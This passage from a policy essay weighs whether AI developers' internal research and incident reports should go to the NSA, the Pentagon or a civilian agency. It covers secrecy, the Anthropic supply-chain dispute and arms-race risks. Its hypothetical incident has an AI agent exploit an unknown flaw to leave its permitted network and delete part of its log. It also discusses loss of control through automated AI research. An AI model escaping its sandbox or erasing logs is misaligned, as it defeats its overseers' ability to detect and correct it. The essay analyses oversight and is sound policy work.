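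That act excludes NSA employees. Other rules protect them when they go to a supervisor, an inspector general or the intelligence committees, but they can't take a retaliation case to the same board. They could also go to prison for giving a reporter classified information. These limits make sense for someone who knows how the agency intercepts messages, but they would also apply to an analyst whose only complaint was that nobody had asked the company a follow-up question about item (a).

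### The criticism of Executive Order 14409

The government's existing scheme for testing AI models is a partial example. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticized the order two weeks after Trump signed it. She heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy organization. She mainly objects that an intelligence agency will judge the country's most powerful models against a classified threshold. Outside researchers, journalists and smaller AI companies won't know what the threshold is, how officials set it or whether they apply it consistently.

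She also objects that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress, gives GAO no role and leaves the public unable to get the criteria or the results through freedom of information requests. She compares this with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where the government publishes at least some of its criteria and keeps records that courts or independent experts can eventually review.

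Hickok concedes that classifying the benchmark keeps adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. The missing role for GAO may matter less than she suggests, because GAO's powers come from statutes, so it can act without the president's invitation. Its limited access to intelligence work would be the obstacle. Her point about freedom of information is stronger, since Exemption 1 and the NSA's own statute would both be grounds for refusing a request.

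Her objection to the missing summary seems right. An official could report that the NSA had tested nine models and that four had passed the threshold, without revealing how the agency tested them. The government hasn't even published the rules of the scheme. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House finalized the voluntary framework in August but still hadn't released it by September 10. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covered and the people with access to it among the unknowns. Disclosing which companies may read the rules would help a foreign spy very little.

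The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published in October, concentrates on the NSA director's two jobs. The director sets the standard and also decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. Iris Liu, who wrote the paper, has two proposals that would leave the scheme otherwise intact:

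- The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a center run by the nonprofit MITRE, as third-party assessors. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.
- NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to a model.

The research centers already have secure facilities, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. Such an assessor could also check a research report, for instance by looking at how a company had classified the tasks in item (a). But the centers Liu names already work for the agencies they would be checking, which might make them reluctant to embarrass those agencies. Their assessments would presumably be secret too. The first proposal would therefore do more to make the NSA's judgments accurate than to let the public see them. The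 second would give the public something to read, and a company that failed to become a trusted partner could compare its record with the criteria.

EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) raises a related problem with NSPM-11, the June memorandum on AI in national security. The Biden memorandum it replaced came with a public framework that banned some uses of AI by national security agencies, singled out others for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. NSPM-11 calls for respect for civil liberties but has no such framework. This is only indirectly relevant to research reports, because the old framework governed what agencies did with AI rather than what companies told them. Still, there are now fewer specific rules, and an inspector general or a committee finds it easier to show that an agency has broken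 a specific rule than that it has neglected a general principle.

### Commerce can go quiet too

What has happened to CAISI may be the best reply to these critics. In June, administration officials told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented the executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. They also had it take down an announcement about its work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. CAISI continued to test models and brief other agencies, but the public no longer saw the results.

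The halt was supposed to last while officials put the order into effect. Five months later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) described CAISI as a tiny office that had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An instruction was enough to stop CAISI from publishing, without any intelligence statute. It quickly lost much of the openness and independence that might make it preferable as the recipient.

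The White House has also delayed an outside check. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, relaying Politico, reported in September that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to Britain's AI Security Institute, a civilian body, until the US government had tested them. The institute did test GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic hadn't given it Claude Mythos 5.1. An American official said the government wanted time to secure its own systems first, which is reasonable if the delay is short. But if a civilian American center can't publish and a foreign one has to wait, the public learns about a new model mainly from the company that sells it.

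The analysts in the Hindustan Times article thought CAISI was unlikely to keep sharing its findings if security agencies gained more control. On that view, its silence is stronger evidence of security officials' growing influence than of how civilian agencies behave. Both readings may be partly right. A new administration could allow CAISI to publish again with a single instruction, and Congress could require it to. Meanwhile, a reporter can still file a request for CAISI's unpublished assessments and make Commerce defend its refusal.

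### What is lost only because the recipient is an intelligence agency?

One way to isolate the effect of choosing the NSA is to compare it with a Commerce Department barred by statute from releasing any part of a company's report, which is probably the most secrecy Congress would impose there. Under that statute, outside researchers couldn't check how a company had counted its tasks, and the public couldn't compare developers. Any fully confidential scheme would have these losses, whichever agency received the reports.

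If Commerce received the reports, some scrutiny would remain possible. A reporter could find out which companies had reported, unless Congress made that confidential too. GAO could sue for the records. A senator on the Commerce Committee could complain at an open hearing that the reports were three months late, or that CAISI had no staff to read them, without revealing a trade secret. A CAISI employee who was punished for making the same complaint could take her case to an independent board.

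The NSA could refuse to confirm that it had any reports, and its overseers would find it much harder to discuss a failure in public. If Congress made the NSA the recipient, it could write exceptions into the law. It would have to override section 6 for basic facts about who had reported, give GAO clear access to the work, and decide what NSA employees could safely disclose. Without those exceptions, the public would have to trust both the company's account and the NSA's response to it.

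Public accountability would suffer little if the NSA received item (d), because Commerce would also keep an attempted break-in secret during an investigation, and the NSA's foreign intelligence could do the most good there. For item (c), the technical details may need to stay secret until the company has fixed the flaw, but other developers need to learn what went wrong, and the public has an interest in how often agents escape. The public would see little of item (b) from either agency, because it could give rivals and spies a target. Accountability would suffer most for item (a), which is the easiest to publish safely and where the NSA has the least to add.

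## Does the agencies' own use of AI compromise them as recipients?

The NSA's secrecy is more of a problem because the agency would have a stake in what the reports contained. It breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, and its parent, the Defense Department, buys AI from the companies that would be reporting. Either role could tempt officials to use a report for something other than oversight, and developers who expected that might write less candid reports. The evidence about the department's behavior as a buyer is much better than the evidence about the effect on candor.

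### An agency that both breaks in and defends

Suppose the agent in item (c) of the hypothetical report left its permitted network by exploiting an unknown flaw in a widely used commercial program. OpenAI's models exploited flaws of this kind when they attacked Hugging Face. A full report would describe the flaw. The NSA's defenders would want the software maker to fix it, but the agency's hackers might first want to use it against foreign networks that run the same program. General Rudd, who would settle a disagreement between them, also commands the military's hackers at Cyber Command.

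The government has a procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a charter the White House published in November 2017, an agency that learns of a new and publicly unknown flaw submits it to a board from about ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Homeland Security, State, Defense and the CIA. The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how much harm they could do with it. It weighs that against what spies, soldiers and police could gain by keeping the flaw secret, and considers the effects on American companies and foreign relations. The charter favors disclosure unless there is an overriding reason for secrecy. If the members can't agree, they vote. They reconsider each withheld flaw every year.

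The NSA runs the board's secretariat, and the public sees little of the results. The DNI's office has said the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in fiscal year 2023, but not how many it kept secret. The best-known case of a flaw kept secret too long involved Microsoft Windows. Former officials told the Washington Post that the NSA had used the flaw for more than five years before someone stole the agency's tool for exploiting it. The NSA then warned Microsoft, which issued a fix in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to disable computers that nobody had updated, including many in British hospitals.

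The NSA would have less power over a software flaw that a developer reports than over one it discovers itself, because the developer can also tell the software maker. The NSA could still ask the developer to wait a few weeks before doing so, and a developer that wanted the agency's business might agree. The NSA could also use the flaw until the fix came out. Requiring the developer to notify the software maker and the government on the same day would remove most of this problem.

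Dangerous capabilities are harder to deal with. The charter covers flaws in products, and a model's skill at breaking into computers isn't one. Suppose item (b) disclosed that the unreleased model could usually take over a common type of industrial controller. American power companies would need a warning, but the NSA might prefer that foreign ones didn't get it. No published procedure appears to cover that choice. The clearinghouse created by Executive Order 14409 handles individual software vulnerabilities, so it would help only after someone had used the model to find them.

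After Edward Snowden's leaks, President Obama appointed the five-member Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies. Its 2013 report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World*, recommended that the NSA concentrate on foreign intelligence and that its Information Assurance Directorate, which did its defensive work, become a separate agency within the Defense Department. The group also wanted different people to lead the NSA and Cyber Command.

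The group reasoned that hackers who have found a way into a system may resist a fix that would lock them out. It also thought that senior managers notice a successful break-in more readily than a day when the defenses held. Outside experts had told the group that they doubted the NSA's commitment to defense, and this doubt made companies harder to work with. The group acknowledged that attackers and defenders learn from each other, but it thought they could keep doing so from separate agencies.

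Obama kept one officer in charge of both the NSA and Cyber Command. In 2016 the NSA merged its defensive and spying directorates, which moved it closer to the arrangement the group had criticized. It created a Cybersecurity Directorate in 2019 but kept it inside the agency, and Rudd's reorganization will keep its cybersecurity center there too. A separate defensive agency would have been a much more suitable recipient for item (c), although it would still have belonged to the Defense Department, which has its own interests as a buyer.

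### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department's 2026 dispute with Anthropic is the best evidence of what can happen when a large customer and an AI developer fall out. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the dispute began.

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the usage policy for the Defense Department allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used the model, so it had to rely on the contract.

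In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" on a new military AI platform. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put a similar clause in all its contracts for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree.

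Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. He said the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3. It rested on two procurement laws, Section 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), so two courts ruled on it.

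Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote the four-page memorandum justifying the designation. The memorandum is dated March 2. On March 4, he emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

The memorandum complained about Anthropic's contract terms and press statements. It also complained that the company's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active military operations. Michael later explained that an unnamed executive had made a comment to a software vendor that worked with the department. The court record doesn't show what the concern was, and Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

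Government lawyers also cited a 2025 problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude had refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic had worked with the government to fix this.

No research report contributed to the designation, but these two episodes are similar enough to worry anyone who has to write such a report. In the first, the department held a private question against the company. In the second, government lawyers brought up a problem that the company had helped to solve. Michael is also designing the government's process for AI incident reports. A developer deciding how much to disclose about item (c) might reasonably wonder whether Michael would see the disclosure during the developer's next contract negotiation.

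### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C., on March 9. The California court temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit began by refusing to suspend the FASCSA designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges didn't want to manage how the department obtained important AI technology during a war.

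On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of the claims in its California case. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found the designation under Section 3252 illegal, because that law concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The ruling left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety* reported that the department was still phasing out Anthropic's products and planned to finish by September 30.

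The D.C. Circuit voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under FASCSA. That law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training a model not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the company's motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". They also quoted the company's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude.

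According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, and did not accept that it had punished the company for its views. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had been worried about threats such as foreign sabotage, and that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

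On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026) thinks this one probably will, because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court doesn't appear to have decided by early December. For now the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

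The two courts disagree about why the department acted, but neither account would reassure a company that had to report to it. If Lin is right, officials punished a company for criticizing them. If the D.C. Circuit is right, an honest description of a model's safeguards can help justify excluding the company that built them, even if everyone agrees that the company meant well. An internal research report would contain such descriptions, probably in more detail than companies already publish.

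The Pentagon's side has a reasonable argument about contracts. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military can't plan around an important supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But a law that made the Pentagon or the NSA the recipient of research reports would remove part of that freedom, since a company that had stopped selling to the military would still have to report to it.

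### The NSA kept using Mythos

The NSA remained interested in Anthropic after the designation. Anthropic briefed senior officials from several agencies on its Mythos model before anyone outside the company could use it, and announced the model on April 7. Within weeks, the NSA was deploying it, according to news reports cited in Lin's order. TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* describes the agency as one of about 40 organizations with early access. The NSA reportedly tried Mythos on its own systems, then started using it to test Microsoft's for vulnerabilities.

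The Financial Times later reported that the NSA was using the model for offensive cyber operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* notes that the newspaper relied on people familiar with the arrangement. TechRepublic says the NSA was exploring offensive uses, while The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* says it was already carrying out such operations. It isn't clear whether Anthropic's engineers take part in live operations. The work wouldn't obviously have broken Anthropic's rules, since its January policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations.

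If Mythos finds a flaw in Microsoft's software, the NSA can help Microsoft fix the flaw or exploit it against a network in China. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which a government board decides whether to disclose a flaw, should apply, but the board would have many more flaws to consider if a model could find hundreds of them. No public information shows whether the process has kept up.

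If OpenAI had to send the NSA a report on its unreleased model, it would also want to be sure that its main competitor's engineers working at the agency couldn't read it. The NSA has long experience of keeping its own staff out of each other's files, so it could probably keep the engineers out of this one, but OpenAI would have to rely on the agency's assurance.

### Would developers report less?

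Nobody appears to have measured whether AI developers tell the government less when they expect a defense or intelligence agency to read their reports. The available evidence concerns related behavior, and it is mixed.

Lin found that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and the government didn't dispute this. Trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that those actions would chill professional debate. But the warnings were about public speech and contracts, and they came from people who wanted Anthropic to win.

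MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a similar warning from 17 former officials, including the former DNI Avril Haines. They told the D.C. Circuit that companies would hesitate to build safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation. Such companies would presumably also hesitate to describe their safeguards in a report, but the officials didn't make that argument.

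Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) advises businesses that do government work to centralize their communications with the government about Anthropic's models, as far as possible, among employees who understand the legal developments. This advice is for contractors that use the models, but if a developer adopted a similar policy, the engineer who noticed the attempted login in item (d) might have to consult a lawyer before contacting the NSA.

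Anthropic's conduct suggests a smaller effect. It kept briefing officials during the lawsuit, gave agencies access to Mythos, and told the State Department about its false visa applications two weeks after losing in the D.C. Circuit. It may have had a special reason to look cooperative, and outsiders can't see what it left out. Still, its conduct is evidence against the prediction that defense involvement will make developers stop sharing information, because Anthropic had the most reason to stop.

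Developers might more plausibly leave out detail. A developer could describe item (c) as "an agent made requests outside its configured network range, and staff corrected the configuration." Or it could explain that the agent had found an unknown flaw, used it twice and deleted part of the log. The first version would contain no false statement and would probably satisfy a form that asked only for a summary. It is conjecture that developers would choose the first version more often if the reader were also a customer.

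The effect might also be the opposite for good news. A developer that hoped to sell its unreleased model to the NSA could write item (b) as a sales pitch, with impressive test results and little about the model's failures.

An inspector general with access to the October guide's parallel notices to the NIST and NSA centers could test this by checking whether the NSA's copies were shorter. If they weren't, the question would remain open, because a company that expected the two offices to compare copies would write one cautious account for both.

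### Do the replies work?

Daily use of AI is a partial argument for making an intelligence or defense agency the recipient, because regular users understand some things about a technology better than others do. Analysts who have used Mythos against real networks will know things about its cyber skills that a short government test would miss. But using a model to find flaws in software doesn't teach anyone how a company has automated its research.

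Regular use also makes an agency dependent. Suppose the escaped agent in item (c) ran on a model that NSA analysts relied on every day. If officials concluded that the model wasn't safe to run, the analysts might lose it, as parts of the agency lost Mythos 5 in June. The prospect of that loss would tempt the NSA to accept a weak explanation from the company. A buyer's interests could also bias its judgment against a supplier, since the department treated one harshly in the Anthropic dispute.

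Limits on use are a better answer. Congress could forbid agencies to use research reports in procurement or offensive operations, which the current rules on sharing don't do. Aviation combines a limit of this kind with a separate recipient. Pilots can report their mistakes to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could punish them. NASA removes the names, and an FAA rule keeps the reports out of enforcement cases unless they involve accidents or crimes. The FAA brought in NASA in the 1970s because it recognized that pilots wouldn't confide in the agency that controlled their licenses.

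Inside the NSA, such a rule would have to work without the separate recipient. The agency could keep the reports in a closed system, record who opened them and let an outside inspector check the records. The inspector could fairly easily tell whether a procurement officer had opened a file, but it would be much harder to tell whether an analyst who had read about a new attack method used it six months later in another job. Rudd would also remain responsible for both the reports and the operations that could benefit from them.

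Civilian departments have conflicts too. The Commerce Department exists largely to promote American business. It runs a program to export American AI, and in August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. Its leaders would have a reason not to make trouble for a successful American AI company. The Interior Department had a similar conflict in its offshore drilling agency, which sold leases, collected royalties and policed safety. The department broke up the agency after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010.

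Commerce's conflict of interest would probably make it too lenient. It has no hackers who would want a flaw left unfixed, but the NSA can influence it. In 2013 newspapers reported, citing Snowden's documents, that the NSA had planted a weakness in an encryption standard published by NIST, the Commerce agency that houses CAISI. NIST told people to stop using the affected method and later withdrew it. A civilian recipient that relied on the NSA for technical advice about a report could take on some of the NSA's conflict of interest.

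Reporting to a civilian agency also wouldn't fully protect a company from political punishment. Trump's February order covered every federal agency, and the Treasury, the State Department and others began cutting off Anthropic within days. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, several offices at the Commerce Department removed the company's products in early March. Commerce followed the order even though it had no dispute of its own with Anthropic over weapons or surveillance.

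## Would reporting to defense agencies militarize AI oversight?

Even if the NSA kept research reports away from its hackers and the Pentagon's buyers, critics could still object that spies and soldiers would bend AI oversight toward military ends. People who say that this would "militarize" oversight may mean any of four claims:

- Officials would judge the risks of automated research by their effect on rivalry with other states, above all China.
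- They would pay less attention to accidents and social harms than to foreign threats.
- Other states would take the arrangement for a weapons program and speed up their own work.
- Knowledge of the most advanced AI systems would gather in the part of government that can use force.

Each could be true without the others. No working scheme exists to test them on, so the evidence comes mostly from arguments about much larger government projects and from what officials say and do now.

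### Would officials put the race with China first?

Suppose officials read item (a) of the hypothetical report, the rise in AI-led research tasks from 5% to 40%, and must decide whether to press the company to slow down and check its agents' work. An official responsible for preventing accidents would ask how much harm the agents might do. One responsible for staying ahead of a foreign military would also ask how far slowing down would set the company back.

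*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, warns that officials could be persuaded to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative is falling behind. It compares this reasoning to the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red". By the paper's account, the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million on the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

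Two officials could agree on every technical fact in the company's report and still disagree about whether to rush, because they differ on how bad a Chinese victory would be. Suppose, for illustration, that both believe rushing would cut the chance of a Chinese victory from 50% to 20%. If one thinks a Chinese victory would be half as bad as losing control of an AI system, rushing looks worthwhile to that official as long as it adds less than 15 percentage points to the risk of losing control. If the other thinks a Chinese victory would be only a hundredth as bad, the limit falls to 0.3 points.

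Clayton, the DNI, told the Wall Street Journal in October that in the AI race "the risk of not being first is high," according to AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). He argued that falling behind would increase known and unknown risks, particularly from adversaries, and that being first would help the United States deal with them. A few days earlier, he had rejected a pause in developing more advanced models, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

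Clayton's argument is fairly convincing about foreign hackers with powerful models, since better American models could help find and fix the flaws those hackers would use. It's much less convincing about item (c), the agent that left its permitted network. The leading company will often be the first to encounter a new kind of failure, with no earlier case to learn from. A lead gives a company time to be careful only if it is willing to give up some of that lead, and Clayton's opposition to a pause suggests he'd be reluctant to ask for that.

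He has also said that the government can promote AI and make it safe at the same time, as it did with aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration was responsible for both for decades, but in 1996, after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, Congress removed promotion from its mission so that it would concentrate on safety.

But officials outside the intelligence agencies think this way too. Clayton said that Trump had insisted on American primacy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called the American companies' lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On November 16 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, so a report sent there would also go to a department that is trying to slow China down.

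Concern about national security can also lead to more oversight. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described a race for global dominance and treated regulation mainly as an obstacle to winning it. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, traces the administration's later caution partly to models that got around their safeguards and partly to Anthropic's Mythos, whose ability to find software flaws made defense against AI-enabled hacking a national security priority. This led to Executive Order 14409, but the order's tests are about cyberattacks, and nobody has shown that worry about China would lead officials to ask how carefully a company reviews its own agents' experiments.

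The present administration largely judges AI by its effect on the race, so Congress has little reason to prefer Commerce over the Defense Department while the president holds that view. If a future president did not, Commerce could change its priorities fairly easily, but the Defense Department would still exist to prepare for conflict with other states.

### Would accidents and social harms get less attention?

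An office with a limited number of analysts has to choose which reports to read first. Suppose an NSA unit receives 40 incident reports in one week and sees signs of foreign involvement in three. A good counterintelligence officer would read those three first. One of the other 37 might describe an agent that had deleted part of its own log, and the unit could leave that report for weeks because it saw no sign of a foreign government.

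Clayton's current job lends some support to this worry. He is responsible for planning the government's response to "SI-enabled threats", a phrase quoted in Mint's opinion piece *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. The committees his task force set up in October cover incident reporting, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. None of them covers jobs, although a separate study of AI's risks, which will consult Nobel laureates, could be broader.

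Clayton thinks existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harms from AI. Those laws help mainly after a product has hurt someone, so they would do little about an agent that escaped inside a company and happened to cause no damage.

Social harms are a weak reason to keep the NSA from being the recipient, because internal research reports would contain little about them. No agency could use a count of AI-led research tasks to determine how many accountants will lose their jobs. Accidents matter much more, since they are among the main reasons to ask for the reports.

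Hendrycks and colleagues offer a good answer on accidents by treating loss of control over AI as one of three threats to national security, alongside hostile states and terrorists. One way to lose control is through what they call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI research and development is fully autonomous rather than AI-assisted as it is today. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

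They think people would probably lose control of such a process if it ran at full speed. Safeguards for current models are unreliable, and nobody can safely rehearse the later stages at full scale. An official who accepted this would care about item (a) even if no spy had targeted the company, because the figure measures how far the company has moved toward fully automated research.

It is unclear whether NSA analysts accept it. The agency put its name to the October guide on AI incidents, which doesn't require a foreign connection, so it is at least willing to hear about accidents. There is no public record of what it has done with such reports. If Congress made the NSA the recipient, Congress could require the agency to respond to every serious incident by a fixed date, so that analysts couldn't set a report aside merely because it didn't involve espionage.

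### Would other governments see a weapons program?

The best argument about foreign reactions concerns a government project to build AI, which is a much bigger step than sending a report. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues picture it as a compound in the American desert where the government gathers chips and researchers to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every mental task) and gain a monopoly on power. Hendrycks and colleagues don't believe China, which could watch the site by satellite, would do nothing while the United States either succeeded or lost control.

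Sending reports to the NSA wouldn't move researchers to a remote government site, but Chinese officials would know that an agency that spies on them was regularly getting secret accounts of the most advanced American AI research. They couldn't easily check that the accounts contained task counts and incident logs rather than plans for weapons.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence would increase the risks of war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. It also argues that countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same, and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, a country could start racing because it mistakenly believes that the other won't hold back.

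Suppose, for illustration, that a country values the outcomes as follows:

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 | 1 |

If the other country holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Holding back is better only when *p* is above one half. If Chinese officials thought there was a 60% chance of American restraint, they would hold back. If news of secret reports to the NSA lowered their estimate to 45%, they would race, even though American plans hadn't changed. Nobody knows how much the news would actually lower their estimate.

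Military involvement could also provoke military responses. Hendrycks and colleagues think major powers are already close to a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect them to sabotage the project. To keep this stable, they recommend clear warnings about how each side would escalate and openness about data centers, which secret reports to the NSA would not increase.

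*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, a rival that wanted to stop one might have only missile strikes left to threaten. The NSA's help with company security could therefore make a crisis more dangerous in one respect, even as it prevented theft. The security help would create this danger, not the reports. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

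A more practical reply is that China probably assumes American intelligence agencies follow American AI closely. The NSA's role in judging unreleased models has been public since June 2026, so Chinese officials already have evidence of military interest.

### What the talks with China suggest

In late September, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, China nevertheless joined the United States in announcing a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American and Chinese texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost the same, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries had already held a first round of talks by then.

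The talks continued after Trump put Clayton in charge of his AI task force in October. On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should work together against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

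So a public role for American intelligence officials hasn't stopped China from cooperating a little. But the talks don't show that either country has slowed down. Bessent said the competition would continue, and in late September Trump said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. China also objected to the new chip restrictions, which a civilian department had issued three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The restrictions probably affect Chinese plans far more than the choice of which office receives American companies' reports.

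The choice of recipient matters more for the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to share. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without authorization.

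If the agent in item (c) got into a Shanghai hospital's computers, the company would tell its government, which would have to convince Chinese officials that the break-in was an accident. The officials would have good reason to doubt a message from the NSA, because the NSA would presumably say the same about one of its own operations. They might find a civilian office more believable, especially if it could send a technician to explain the agent's logs. That office would still want to ask the NSA privately whether American hackers had been in the same computers.

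Defense agencies can run a communication line to a rival, as the Pentagon has done with the American end of the hotline to Moscow since 1963. But that line carries messages between national leaders, who don't have to trust the people running the equipment. In the hospital case, Chinese officials would be relying on the sender's own account of what happened. Triolo also said that the channel's survival would depend on how well both sides protected sensitive information. The NSA has more experience of that than CAISI.

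### Would knowledge and force end up in the same hands?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the government should control the most powerful AI. In *IV. The Project*, from his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government project to build it by 2027 or 2028. AI companies might work with the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He said his main claim was a prediction, but he also argued that such a project would be the least bad option. As of early December 2026, the companies were still private and government testing of their models was still voluntary.

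He argues that superintelligence would be a military weapon, at least at first, and that elected governments should control weapons. He warns that a chief executive with sole command of it might be able to overthrow the government. He points out that the armed forces could already seize power but that laws, courts and democratic habits have long restrained them, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies failed their first test.

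This is a serious argument against leaving companies to oversee themselves, but it doesn't show that only defense agencies should see what the companies have built. One of the checks Aschenbrenner mentions, generals refusing illegal orders, may also weaken as AI improves. If AI did the generals' staff work, operated the drones and wrote the software, a president or commander might need far fewer people to agree to such an order.

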